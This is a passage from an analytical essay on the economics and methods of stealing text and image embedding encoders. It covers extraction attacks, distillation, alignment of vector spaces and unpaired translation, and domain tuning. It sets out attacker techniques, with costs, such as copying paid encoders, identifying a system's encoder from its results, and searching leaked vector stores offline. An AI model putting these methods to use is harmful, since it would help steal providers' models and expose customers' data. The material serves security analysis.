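### Image encoders, when theft was the cheap option

Researchers stole image encoders before anyone copied a commercial text encoder for search. Two attacks published in 2022 looked cheap because the papers compared the cost of stealing an encoder with the cost of training one from scratch.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, kept the number of queries down with a simple trick. Image encoders of that period learned to return similar vectors for a picture and for altered versions of it, such as a mirror image or a grey version. The thief can therefore ask for one vector per picture and train the copy to return it for the altered versions as well. If *t* is the target, *s* the copy and *A* a random alteration, the loss over *n* pictures is

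$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\|t(x_i)-s(x_i)\|+\lambda\,\|t(x_i)-s(A(x_i))\|\Bigr]$$

The weight *λ* was 20, so the altered pictures counted for much more than the originals. In a test on a small encoder with 2,500 pictures, a classifier built on the copy recognised 79.2 per cent of traffic signs, compared with 51.5 per cent without the altered pictures. Querying the target for every altered version took 252,500 queries and was no better. A thief who sent no queries and trained an encoder on the same 2,500 pictures reached 71.4 per cent, so using the target's answers added about eight points on this task.

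Liu and colleagues then attacked two much larger targets. One was CLIP, an OpenAI encoder that learned from 400 million images with captions. The other was a paid encoder from Clarifai, which charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries. To judge the copies, they trained classifiers on the vectors and measured the percentage of test images that these classified correctly:

| Task | CLIP | CLIP copy | Clarifai | Clarifai copy |
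|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.66 | 96.56 | 97.39 | 97.04 |
| Items of clothing | 90.37 | 84.75 | 89.57 | 88.15 |
| House numbers | 70.87 | 71.27 | 67.21 | 68.42 |
| Traffic signs | 80.46 | 74.50 | 61.00 | 58.16 |

The CLIP copy needed 113,000 pictures and 53.9 hours on one GPU. OpenAI had used 592 GPUs for 432 hours, about 4,700 times as many GPU-hours, though on different hardware. The Clarifai copy took 5,000 queries, $16 and six minutes of training. Getting Clarifai's vectors for all the pictures in the four tasks cost $931.60, so a customer with that many pictures would have saved over $900 by stealing the encoder first.

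These results show that the copies were useful for easy classification tasks, such as sorting digits or traffic signs, but they are weak evidence of how well the copies would work for search. Finding one photograph among millions requires a much better encoder, because small errors in the vectors can change the ranking.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) proposed another attack, Cont-Steal, in *Can't Steal?*. It trains the copy to place its vector for a picture close to the target's vector for the same picture and far from the vectors for other pictures. They copied a small encoder without access to its training pictures, then tested a classifier that used the copy on ten kinds of everyday object. It reached 71.4 per cent accuracy with Cont-Steal's copy, against 45.7 per cent with a copy from a conventional attack that only matched vectors. Tamber and colleagues tried a similar method on text,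 but plain cosine matching gave them better copies. The best way to train a copy seems to depend on the target and the data.

Sha and colleagues estimate that Cont-Steal costs about $12 and takes under an hour of training, while training the same small encoder from scratch costs $58.68 and takes 20 hours. Queries account for $10 of the $12, at $1 per 1,000. The estimate may be too low, because Wu and colleagues point out that Cont-Steal alters every picture afresh and queries the target again on each pass through the data. With 2,500 pictures and 100 passes, the settings Wu and colleagues used for their own attack, that would take 250,000 queries and cost $250. Training a small encoder from scratch would then be cheaper than stealing it. The saving is much clearer for an encoder the size of CLIP, which Wu and colleagues later copied in 16.2 GPU-hours.

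But CLIP was already free. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that stealing it was "not practically relevant", and used it to show what would happen if companies kept later image encoders private. Some companies did, but others released strong encoders that developers now build into products. Elastic's *jina-embeddings-v5-omni*, for example, uses a SigLIP 2 encoder from one open Alibaba model for images and video, and a Whisper encoder from another for audio. Its developers didn't have to query a paid service to get either. For general-purpose image work, developers no longer have to choose between stealing an encoder and spending the 255,744 GPU-hours that made theft look cheap in 2022.

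### Learning from an open teacher

The technique behind extraction also has a lawful use called distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". A developer who wants a small, fast encoder can distill it from an open model without stealing one.

*jina-embeddings-v5-text* (Akram, Sturua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jina AI trained its small encoder to imitate Qwen3-Embedding-4B. The encoder started from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small open language model. In the first stage of training, Jina AI used a linear layer and a cosine loss, much as Tamber and colleagues did.

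The training texts came from over 300 datasets in more than 30 languages, so they were much more varied than the thieves' single source. Akram and colleagues then froze the student's weights and trained small add-on modules for search, text similarity, clustering and classification. They found that imitation plus these modules worked better than imitation alone.

An open teacher also gives the developer more control. The Qwen encoder accepts written instructions about what a vector will be used for, and Akram and colleagues found that the default instruction, written for web search, worked poorly for clustering. They changed the instruction to identifying the topic of each text and distilled again. A thief can do this only to the extent that the paid service offers such options, and must pay for each new set of vectors.

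Jina AI's own figures suggest that a student distilled from an open teacher can beat OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the paid encoders that Tamber and colleagues copied. In its announcement of an earlier open model, *jina-embeddings-v4*, the company reports a score of 66.49 on multilingual retrieval, against 59.27 for OpenAI's model. According to Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text*, the small distilled encoder trails jina-embeddings-v4 by only 0.34 points on an average of five retrieval benchmarks, with less than a fifth as many parameters.

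NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Embed-1B-BF16* (2026) describes a longer process. NVIDIA trained an open three-billion-parameter language model as an encoder, then pruned it to two billion parameters by removing the parts that mattered least. It restored some of the lost accuracy by distilling from its own 8B encoder, then repeated both steps to reach 1.14 billion parameters. The training set had more than 8.5 million data points, about as many as the thieves used.

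Smaller projects do the same. *MoganBert-TR* describes a Turkish encoder with 149 million parameters, distilled from the open Qwen3-Embedding-8B. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) lists several other compact distilled encoders and notes that a student can learn from the teacher's similarity scores without matching its internals. *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025) extends the method to several teachers, as Tamber and colleagues did with two paid ones.

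Lawful students lose about as much in search as stolen copies do:

| Student | Teacher | Retrieval test | Teacher's score | Student's score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large copy | Cohere (paid) | BEIR | 52.8 | 47.1 | 5.7 |
| BERT-large copy | OpenAI (paid) | BEIR | 52.5 | 46.7 | 5.8 |
| Nemotron 1B | Nemotron 8B (open) | RTEB, public tasks | 78.46 | 72.38 | 6.1 |
| MoganBert-Embed | Qwen3-Embedding-8B (open) | Turkish MTEB | 64.46 | 59.58 | 4.9 |

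The tests differ, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence. But it suggests that a loss of five or six points is normal when a small model imitates a much larger one, rather than a weakness specific to the 2024 theft. The loss may also be mostly in search. Across all tasks, *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports 68.30 for the student and 68.66 for its teacher, and the student was better at classification and clustering. A thief who wants a copy to classify or cluster texts may therefore lose little, though open encoders are also good at those tasks.

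Licences sometimes limit this route. Jina AI released its distilled encoder under a licence that forbids commercial use without a separate agreement. A company that needs commercial rights can use NVIDIA's encoder or distil its own student from one of the Qwen encoders. However, distilling from an open teacher cannot produce a student that reproduces a paid encoder's vectors.

### What the provider loses

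Theft costs a provider only the revenue it would otherwise have kept. Suppose 100 customers replace a paid encoder with a stolen copy, but 90 of them would have switched to an open encoder anyway. The theft cost the provider only the revenue from the other ten.

The case for calling this loss negligible now is that a copy adds little to what competitors already give away. Customers who care about price can download an encoder that beats OpenAI's, and those who care about the last few points of accuracy will probably lose them by copying. Customers who still pay may do so mainly to avoid running a model themselves, which they would have to do with a stolen copy. Jina AI sells access to an encoder that anyone can download, so publishing the weights evidently hasn't made the paid service pointless. But the example is weakened by the encoder's noncommercial licence, which means a business needs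 Jina AI's permission to run the free version.

Theft could still take revenue from a provider that free open encoders have not. Customers with large stores of the provider's vectors have stayed because switching to an open encoder would mean embedding every document again. A copy of the provider's encoder lets them keep those vectors, encode only the queries, and stop paying at once. For Cohere's encoder, leaving this way would cost a few hundred dollars and lower accuracy by 0.9 points.

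Liu and colleagues warn that a thief could also sell access to the copy as a rival service. Other customers could then switch to it without training anything themselves, and the rival would have no research costs to recover. A provider whose encoder is clearly better than the open ones, or handles media they don't, has more to lose from this than OpenAI would from a copy of text-embedding-3-large.

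Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different customers. For new customers who want general text search, open encoders have already done nearly all the damage a copy could do. The remaining loss comes mostly from customers with stored vectors. For them, the query-only copy of Cohere's encoder was almost as good as the original, but the copy of OpenAI's lost 5.1 points, which many customers would notice. Providers collect most of their fee for a stored collection when the customer first embeds it. If the customer then leaves, the provider loses only the fees for later queries and new documents, which may be small unless the search system is busy.

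## What a copy has that an equally good open encoder lacks

An accurate copy places texts in the target's own vector space, which an open encoder with the same benchmark score does not. This helps anyone who already holds vectors from the target, because a search works only if the query and the documents are in the same space. It may also help someone who wants to predict what a particular search system will return. The repaired fourth premise is therefore wrong to claim that an open encoder serves every purpose equally well. But it's possible to place texts in the target's space without stealing the encoder. A few cents' worth of the target's vectors may be enough to align an open encoder with the target, and Voyage AI gives away an encoder that shares a space with its paid ones.

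### Equal scores, incompatible vectors

As the earlier dog-search example showed, an encoder ranks documents in the same order after a rotation of all its vectors. For any rotation *R*,

$$(Rq)\cdot(Rd)=q\cdot d$$

Training therefore has no reason to prefer one orientation to another, and the outcome depends on accidents such as the starting weights. Suppose encoder B turns every vector of encoder A by 90 degrees, and document 1 is the right answer to the query:

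| Encoder | Document 1 | Document 2 | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Either encoder alone ranks document 1 first. But if a customer searches A's stored vectors with B's query vector, the cosine is −0.6 for document 1 and 0.8 for document 2, so the search returns the wrong document.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this incompatibility in five small open encoders. The researchers took a text's vector from one encoder and ranked 8,192 vectors from another by how close they were to it. When the two encoders were built from different language models, their vectors for the same text had an average cosine between −0.03 and 0.04. The matching text ranked about 4,100th on average, which is no better than chance.

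Three of the encoders, E5, GTE and Stella, started from BERT. Between these, the average cosine was 0.38 to 0.68, and the right text came first at least 99 per cent of the time. They seem to have inherited much of their orientation from BERT. If Cohere also built its encoder from BERT, as Tamber and colleagues suspect, an open encoder with the same ancestor might be partly compatible with it from the start. But finding the vector for an identical text is easier than finding the best answer to a question, so these results don't show that search would work well with a mixture of the two encoders' vectors.

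### Keeping an index without its provider

When Tamber and colleagues used query-only copies to search the target's stored vectors, scores fell by 0.9 points for Cohere and 5.1 for OpenAI. An open encoder from an unrelated base model would return almost random results in the same test, however good it was on its own.

A query-only copy usually saves the customer little money, though. At OpenAI's price, embedding a million 20-token queries a day costs about $950 a year, and the customer would need a machine to run the copy. Privacy or speed may be a better reason to use a copy.

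The other saving comes from not having to embed the documents again. MongoDB's *MoE & Shared Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes customers as "locked in" once they have indexed a large collection. For a collection of 10 million documents averaging 1,000 tokens, the bill would be:

| Way of embedding 10 billion tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, at $0.13 per million tokens | $1,300 |
| Cohere, at $0.10 per million tokens | $1,000 |
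| Own machine, encoder the size of BERT large | $80 |
| Own machine, encoder with 8 billion parameters | $1,800 |

The first two rows use the prices that Tamber and colleagues list. OpenAI's customer guide implies the same price today if a page has about 800 tokens. The last two rows scale up what Tamber and colleagues paid for one training pass. They are probably too high, because training takes more computing than embedding.

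On these figures, a company with 10 million documents can leave its provider for less than $2,000, so a copy that costs up to $286 to make saves it little. With a billion documents, the OpenAI bill would be $130,000 and the copy would still cost no more than $286, but the company would have to accept the copy's lower accuracy. Switching costs therefore give a company a real reason to steal an encoder only if its collection is very large or it no longer has the original texts.

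MongoDB, which owns Voyage AI, argues that embedding the documents usually costs little compared with embedding queries over the years. In the example, the cost of embedding queries would take about 16 months to match the $1,300 document bill at a million queries a day, and more than a thousand years at a thousand a day. MongoDB's claim is true of busy systems with modest collections, which are also the ones where a query-only copy would save the most.

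A copy can also keep working after the provider ends the service. In its customer documentation, *Text Embeddings*, Voyage AI marks several older encoders as deprecated and asks customers to move to voyage-3. According to Vercel's *Voyage 4*, moving from the voyage-3 generation to the next means embedding and indexing everything again, because the two use different embedding spaces. If a provider switches off an old encoder, customers can no longer search the vectors they stored from it. A copy would keep the old collection searchable, and so would the original weights if the provider released them.

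The same ability is useful to someone who has stolen a company's vector database but not the documents. With a compatible encoder, the thief can embed a phrase such as "pending redundancies" and check whether any stored vectors lie close to it. The thief could also buy the query vector from the provider for a fraction of a cent, but the advantage of using a copy is that the provider never receives the query.

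### Good encoders return different documents

Two encoders can differ even after any difference in orientation between them is removed. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) showed this by comparing which documents 19 encoders retrieve from five of the BEIR search collections. Five of these encoders had MTEB averages within half a point of each other: OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large with 64.59, Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 with 64.47, and three open ones with 64.23 to 64.68.

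To compare two encoders' results, they divided the number of passages in both lists by the number in either:

$$J(C,C')=\frac{|C\cap C'|}{|C\cup C'|}$$

This is the Jaccard index. If two lists of ten share seven passages, they contain 13 different passages between them, and the index is 7/13, or 0.54. If they share six, it is 6/14, or 0.43. Most pairs of encoders scored below 0.5, so they typically shared fewer than seven of their top ten. The most similar encoders scored only slightly above 0.6, which means they shared seven or eight.

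The most similar group was UAE-Large-V1, mxbai-embed-large-v1 and bge-large-en-v1.5, all open. Caspari and colleagues also measured centred kernel alignment, which compares the similarities among one encoder's vectors with those among another's and ignores rotation. By this measure the three were almost identical. Their top-ten lists still differed, because many passages are almost equally similar to a query and a slight change in the vectors can reorder them.

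The experiment used only 25 queries per collection and split documents into 256-token passages. Two encoders that returned neighbouring passages from the same document would count as disagreeing, although a reader might find either useful. Caspari and colleagues therefore probably overstate the practical difference between the encoders. But the difference is still an obstacle for someone who needs to know whether a particular passage will reach the top ten.

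An attacker who wants to predict a system's results would first have to know which encoder it uses. Raelijohn and colleagues found that an attacker can work this out from the documents the system returns. The attacker sends a query, runs the same search with each candidate encoder and rules out any that retrieves a different set. Some of the most informative queries are random strings or instructions such as "Short answer only", for which encoders tend to retrieve different documents. The method requires access to the candidate encoders and to the documents being searched, such as Wikipedia.

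If the system turns out to use an open encoder, the attacker can download it and predict the results exactly, apart from any later reranking. If it uses a paid encoder, the attacker can buy vectors from the same service, which gives better predictions than an imperfect copy. A copy is worth having for this purpose only if the attacker needs very many predictions, wants to avoid being noticed, or needs the weights, which some attacks prepared on a surrogate require.

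A copy should predict the target's results much better than a good open encoder would, since it was trained to match the target's vectors, but this is also uncertain. The retrieval scores that Tamber and colleagues report don't show whether it does, because two encoders can get the same score while retrieving different documents.

### Aligning an open encoder with paired vectors

The best objection to the value of a copy is that an attacker can instead translate an open encoder's vectors into the target's space. If the two spaces differ mainly by a rotation, the attacker only has to find that rotation.

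Suppose the attacker has *n* texts with a vector *a<sub>i</sub>* from the open encoder and a vector *b<sub>i</sub>* from the target. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the rotation or reflection *W* that brings the first set as close as possible to the second:

$$W^*=\arg\min_{W^\top W=I}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|Wa_i-b_i\|^2=VU^\top,\qquad\text{where}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_ib_i^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The second equation is a singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation. The method discards the stretch Σ and combines the two rotations. In the example with encoders A and B, the two documents provide the pairs, and the result is

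$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\begin{pmatrix}-0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

B's query now equals A's, and the search finds the right document. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the attacker needs at least 1,024 suitably different pairs to determine the rotation completely. At OpenAI's price, 10,000 passages of 75 tokens would cost about 10 cents to embed. A customer who has kept both the documents and their vectors already has the pairs and needs no queries. If the open encoder's vectors contain a different number of values from the target's, a general linear map can replace the rotation.

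Alignment is still extraction, strictly speaking, but it trains only the final map on the target's outputs, whereas Tamber and colleagues trained the whole network. Alignment therefore shows that a good open encoder makes a rough form of theft possible with very few queries, not that theft is unnecessary. That makes limiting large volumes of queries a weaker defence against copying.

A rotation can't remove the disagreements that Caspari and colleagues found, because rotating both the queries and the documents that an attacker encodes with the open encoder leaves every ranking unchanged. An aligned encoder can search a store of the target's vectors, but it predicts a system's results no better than the open encoder does without alignment. A fully trained copy can also learn how the target arranges documents relative to each other.

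More flexible maps don't always work well either. *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) tested translation between versions of TESSERA, an encoder for satellite data. A small neural network trained on paired vectors produced translations with an average cosine of 0.962 to the true vectors, but the vector nearest to the translation was the right one for only 28 per cent of the 1,278 test items. This can happen when an encoder's vectors are so close together that wrong items also have cosines above 0.9. Translating from the first version to the latest through an intermediate one raised the network's squared error by half. A customer who kept translating an old collection instead of embedding it again could lose accuracy with each new version.

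TESSERA's vectors may behave differently from those of text encoders. Still, high cosine similarity alone is weak evidence that an aligned encoder or a stolen copy can replace the target in search.

### Translating without pairs

Jha and colleagues translated between embedding spaces without any paired vectors. Their method, vec2vec, is meant for an attacker who has found a collection of vectors but has neither the texts nor access to the encoder. The attacker embeds other texts with a known encoder, then looks for a translation that makes the two collections of vectors match.

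The two documents in the earlier example show why this is difficult. Reflecting B's vectors with (*x*, *y*) → (−*x*, *y*) also places them exactly on A's two vectors, but each lands on the other document's vector. Without labels, the attacker can't tell the reflection from the correct rotation. With thousands of vectors, the uneven pattern of clusters and gaps should leave far fewer plausible matches.

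In vec2vec, a small neural network converts each vector into a shared intermediate space, and another converts it into the target's space. Further networks try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them. This alone could produce believable vectors attached to the wrong texts, so the training loss also penalises three kinds of error. A vector must survive a trip to the intermediate space and back to its own. It must also survive translation to the other encoder's space and back, which adds a penalty of

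$$\|F_2(F_1(x))-x\|^2$$

where *F*<sub>1</sub> translates in one direction and *F*<sub>2</sub> in the other. The third penalty keeps similarities between pairs of vectors consistent across the spaces. For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues tried leaving out the second or third penalty. The share of texts matched correctly fell from 91 per cent to zero each time.

They trained each translator on two separate sets of a million short texts from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then tested it on new texts from the same source, in batches of 8,192, and on 8,192 medical records. These are the percentages of texts whose own vector came first:

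| Translation | Wikipedia, untranslated | Wikipedia, translated | Medical, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0 | 99 | 60 |
| Granite to GTE | 0 | 95 | 8 |
| GTR to E5 | 0 | 84 | 1 |
| GTE to E5 (both from BERT) | 100 | 99 | 54 |

The results on familiar text are remarkable for a method trained without matching pairs. They are much worse on the medical records, which use vocabulary that is rare in the training text. Translating between GTE and E5 made matching worse, since 98 per cent of the medical records had matched correctly without it. The average cosine again barely reflects the problem. For translation from Granite to GTE, it fell only from 0.87 on familiar text to 0.85 on the medical records, while the share of correct matches fell from 95 per cent to 8.

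Jha and colleagues also tested image search with CLIP. They translated caption embeddings from Granite's space into CLIP's and used them to search 5,000 photographs. The right photograph appeared in the first 16 results for 23 per cent of captions, against 75 per cent when CLIP encoded the captions itself. Any success is notable because Granite was never trained on images, but these results are too poor for the method to replace CLIP.

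Training was also slow and unreliable. Most translators took one to seven days to train on a GPU, and one pair with a four-billion-parameter Qwen encoder took 20 days. For unrelated encoders, only three of 15 training runs reached 80 per cent correct matches in the time allowed.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) removed most of these practical difficulties. The method groups each set of vectors into clusters, then matches clusters across the two sets by comparing each cluster's similarities to the others in its own set. It applies Procrustes to the resulting approximate pairs and repeats the matching with the improved map. Dar used 60,000 texts instead of two million, and each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The method matched between 96 and 100 per cent of texts correctly, including 98 per cent from GTR to E5, compared with 84 per cent for vec2vec. Some runs between GTR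 and GTE reached a worse solution and matched about 90 per cent correctly.

This replicates the main result and suggests that these encoders' spaces differ by little more than a rotation, at least on this kind of text. But Dar used the same five small encoders and dataset as Jha and colleagues, and neither experiment included a paid encoder.

*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) did include OpenAI's vectors, and its results suggest that a single rotation is too simple. When two texts were close together in one encoder's space, the distance between them was a good predictor of their distance in the other, with correlations above 0.8 in one dataset. For texts far apart, the correlation fell almost to zero. A rotation preserves all distances, so it can't map one space exactly onto the other if their long distances differ.

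Their own method compares each vector with nearby reference points instead. With 15 known pairs, it linked over 90 per cent of the shared documents in a collection of financial texts embedded by OpenAI's encoder and an open Mistral one. The method works only if the attacker has embedded many of the same documents, and it identifies stored vectors but doesn't encode new queries. A competitor with the same public reports could use it to find out which ones a company has indexed.

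Translation without pairs is most useful against leaked vectors from an unknown encoder, including for reconstructing their text after alignment. A paying customer of the target doesn't need it, since a few thousand real pairs cost almost nothing and avoid the risk of matching the wrong clusters. The argument that a copy is unnecessary therefore depends mainly on alignment with pairs. It is still unclear how well an aligned open encoder would search a paid encoder's index. If it lost less than the 5.1 points that the copy of OpenAI's encoder lost, a full copy would have little advantage for customers with stored vectors.

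### When the provider gives away the space

Customers of Voyage AI's newest encoders don't even need alignment. The four Voyage 4 encoders share one space, and the smallest is free to download, according to MongoDB's *The Voyage 4 series now available*. Voyage AI's *voyage-4-nano* lists this smallest encoder at 340 million parameters with an Apache 2.0 licence, and says its vectors "can be directly compared and used interchangeably" with those of the three paid encoders.

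A customer can pay once to embed documents with voyage-4-large, the best of the four, and then encode every query with nano on their own hardware. A thief would get the same arrangement from a query-only copy, but using nano is lawful, free and probably more accurate, since Voyage AI could train the encoders to be compatible. However, the compatibility claim comes from the company itself, and its model card gives no retrieval score for nano's queries against the large encoder's documents.

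MongoDB recommends another paid encoder, voyage-4-lite, for live queries and tells customers that the shared space can cut their costs. MongoDB also sells the database that stores the vectors, so it may gain more from customers who stay than it loses in query fees. A provider that sells only embeddings might decide differently.

Nobody needs to steal a Voyage 4 model to get access to its vector space, because the published nano model uses the same coordinates. A thief could still want voyage-4-large for its extra accuracy, and the shared coordinates would make nano a convenient starting point for that copy. Publishing nano also increases the risk to customers whose vectors leak, because anyone who obtains a store of Voyage 4 vectors can use nano to search it offline, without an account and without leaving a record at the provider.

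## Encoders tuned on private domain data

Public leaderboards, even with RTEB's private datasets, can't show how well an encoder will search a hospital's records or a drug company's files. An encoder tuned on such documents might beat every open one and be worth stealing. But in published tests on law and finance, tuned encoders lead the best open ones by only a few points in search. An organisation can also get much of the benefit by adapting an open encoder itself. Expert judgements about which document answers which question are harder to replace, and a stolen copy of the encoder captures only part of their value.

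### Why general encoders miss specialist documents

*Adapting General-Purpose Embedding Models to Private Datasets Using Keyword-based Retrieval* (Wei, Han and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a pharmaceutical company whose staff search for an internal product code, PHX-121. The code was not in a general encoder's training data, so the encoder may place the query near documents about other products. Keyword search doesn't have this problem because it only has to match the string.

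Familiar words can also mislead an encoder. Tang and Yang (2025) point out in *FinMTEB* that "liability" has a negative sense in financial text but elsewhere is a neutral word for legal responsibility. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, says that a general encoder struggles to separate relevant legal passages from the rest because they are fairly similar compared with the whole range of text it handles.

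Domain tuning means training an encoder further on texts from one field or organisation. Each training example contains a query *q*, a relevant passage *d*<sup>+</sup> and some irrelevant passages *d*<sup>−</sup>. The usual contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is low when the query is much closer to the relevant passage than to the others:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{\cos(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

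The temperature *τ* sets how sensitive the loss is to small differences in cosine similarity. Suppose *τ* is 0.1, the query is about how to store PHX-121, and the right passage has a cosine of 0.70. If the only irrelevant passage is a canteen menu with a cosine of 0.10, the loss is 0.002 and training changes almost nothing. If it is the storage instructions for PHX-112, with a cosine of 0.75, the loss is 0.97 and training moves the embeddings of the two products apart.

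Developers call such near misses hard negatives. *Efficient fine-tuning methodology of text embedding models for information retrieval* (2024) cites earlier research which found that irrelevant passages far from the query slow training. In *GreenLeaf Law Embed Tiny*, Saka (2026) reports that a small legal encoder scored 68.8 on a set of legal search tests when its irrelevant passages were chosen at random, and 75.1 when they came from the same jurisdiction, area of law and period. These figures come only from the encoder's developer.

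### Measured gains in finance and law

FinMTEB is a financial counterpart to MTEB, with 64 English and Chinese datasets. Tang and Yang also tuned an open encoder, e5-mistral-7b-instruct, to make a financial one called Fin-E5. They started from questions and answers that finance experts had checked. An open language model then guessed who might use each text, such as an equity analyst, and wrote new queries and documents for that kind of person. Tuning took only 100 training steps. These are some of the results on the English datasets, on a scale from 0 to 100:

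| Encoder | Access | Retrieval | Classification | All seven task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-mistral-7b-instruct | open | 67.49 | 64.49 | 64.75 |
| Fin-E5 (the same encoder, tuned) | open | 71.05 | 75.65 | 67.67 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | open | 70.61 | 63.93 | 63.22 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | paid | 71.12 | 65.96 | 66.13 |
| voyage-3-large | paid | 74.63 | 68.61 | 67.65 |

Tuning raised Fin-E5's retrieval score by 3.6 points, which brought it level with OpenAI's encoder. Voyage AI's general encoder still scored 3.6 points higher, and the open NV-Embed-v2 came within half a point of Fin-E5 without financial tuning. The largest gain was in classification, but Fin-E5 got worse at clustering and at comparing summaries with their originals, so Tang and Yang go too far when they conclude that domain-adapted encoders consistently beat general ones.

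The results for law are similar. *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (Butler, Butler and Malec, 2025) tested 21 encoders on ten collections of judgments, legislation, contracts and official guidance. Kanon 2 Embedder, tuned largely on legal documents, came first with an nDCG@10 of 86.03. The best open encoder, the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 82.96. Butler, Butler and Malec work for Isaacus, which makes Kanon 2, but they published the data and code, so others can check the result.

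A specialist encoder's lead may not last long. Voyage AI released its legal encoder, voyage-law-2, in April 2024 after training it on a trillion tokens of legal text, according to Vercel's *Voyage Law 2*. It scored 79.63 on MLEB, three points below the general-purpose Qwen encoder that Alibaba released 14 months later. The two were level on judgments, but voyage-law-2 was almost ten points behind on legislation and official guidance. Vercel also repeats Voyage AI's claim that voyage-law-2 beats OpenAI's larger encoder by 6 per cent on eight legal datasets, but the difference on MLEB is 0.7 points.

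Open encoders perform similarly to specialist ones in these two fields, so the premise that open encoders match paid ones roughly holds. But most of the test material is public, and general encoders may have trained on similar text. Tuning could help more on unpublished files.

### Harvey's commissioned encoder

Harvey commissioned its own encoder from Voyage AI. Voyage AI started from voyage-law-2 and trained it on more than 20 billion tokens of US case law, then on example questions for which Harvey's legal researchers had marked the relevant cases. In Harvey's own test, the encoder returned nearly 25 per cent less irrelevant material in its top results than the next best off-the-shelf encoders. Its vectors are also a third as long, which saves storage and speeds up searches.

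Nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked the 25 per cent figure, and the rivals named in the announcement are older encoders from Google and OpenAI. The announcement also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the case law and how much from the researchers' annotations. A competitor could collect US judgments too, since they are mostly public, but it would have to pay lawyers to produce its own version of Harvey's annotated questions. Harvey also planned encoders for individual law firms and companies, which might train on documents no competitor could collect.

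### How far cheap tuning gets

An organisation that lacks annotated questions can generate training data automatically and tune an open encoder on it. If this works well enough, few organisations need to buy or steal a specialist encoder. Wei and colleagues tested this with a method called BMEmbed. A language model extracts events from the organisation's documents and generates queries about them. BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare words, then ranks the passages for each query.

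BMEmbed takes one passage from each of several bands of this ranking and trains the encoder to reproduce their relative scores. If *r<sub>j</sub>* is the BM25 score of passage *j* and *s<sub>j</sub>* its cosine similarity to the query, the loss for that query is

$$L=-\sum_{j}p_j\log\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}},\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{r_j/\alpha}}{\sum_i e^{r_i/\alpha}}$$

A small *α* puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring passage, and a larger one spreads it out. The method needs no human labels. Tuning a seven-billion-parameter encoder took about eight GPU-hours, using 685 to 5,972 generated queries per collection.

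Wei and colleagues call their three test collections private, but they are public datasets that appeared after the encoders they tuned. The table shows the percentage of queries with a relevant passage among the first four results, using e5-mistral-7b-instruct:

| Method | Financial news | Financial reports | Legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 65.0 | 46.2 | 7.6 |
| Untuned encoder | 55.0 | 36.6 | 17.4 |
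| Encoder tuned with a contrastive loss | 48.3 | 46.8 | 16.7 |
| Encoder tuned with BMEmbed | 71.5 | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Untuned encoder combined with BM25 | 67.6 | 47.4 | 19.1 |

On the financial collections, the untuned encoder did worse than keyword search, and BMEmbed improved it by 16.5 and 11.8 points. But combining the untuned encoder's results with BM25's brought most of the same improvement without any training. This method, reciprocal rank fusion, adds up a score for each passage from its rank in the two lists:

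$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{1}{40+\text{rank}_{\text{BM25}}(d)}+\frac{1}{40+\text{rank}_{\text{encoder}}(d)}$$

A passage that BM25 ranks first and the encoder ranks 30th gets a combined score of 0.039, ahead of a passage ranked 15th in both lists. A company can therefore fix many failed searches for codes like PHX-121 by adding keyword search to a downloaded encoder.

On the legal texts, which were harder, BM25 ranked a relevant passage first for only 0.12 per cent of the queries. Tuning on its rankings raised the encoder's score by less than two points and a smaller encoder's by four. Training on keyword rankings can make an encoder give weight to an unfamiliar code, but it helps less when the right passage shares few words with the question.

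Better synthetic data might help with such questions. The contrastive tuning in the table, which used passages a language model had picked as evidence, lowered the score on two of the three collections. Wei and colleagues suspect that errors in this evidence caused the drop. *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025) reports better results from training encoders to imitate a cross-encoder, the type of model that rerankers use. It concludes that synthetic data can rival human-written queries and relevance judgements, but that the cross-encoder's quality limits the result.

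Language models can also do some of the relevance rating. *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers* (2026) tuned a small model to rate how relevant files and messages were to workplace searches. On 923 query–document pairs, it agreed with human ratings as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o did. This is good evidence that small models can rate results for ordinary office searches, but judging whether a precedent answers a legal question may require a lawyer.

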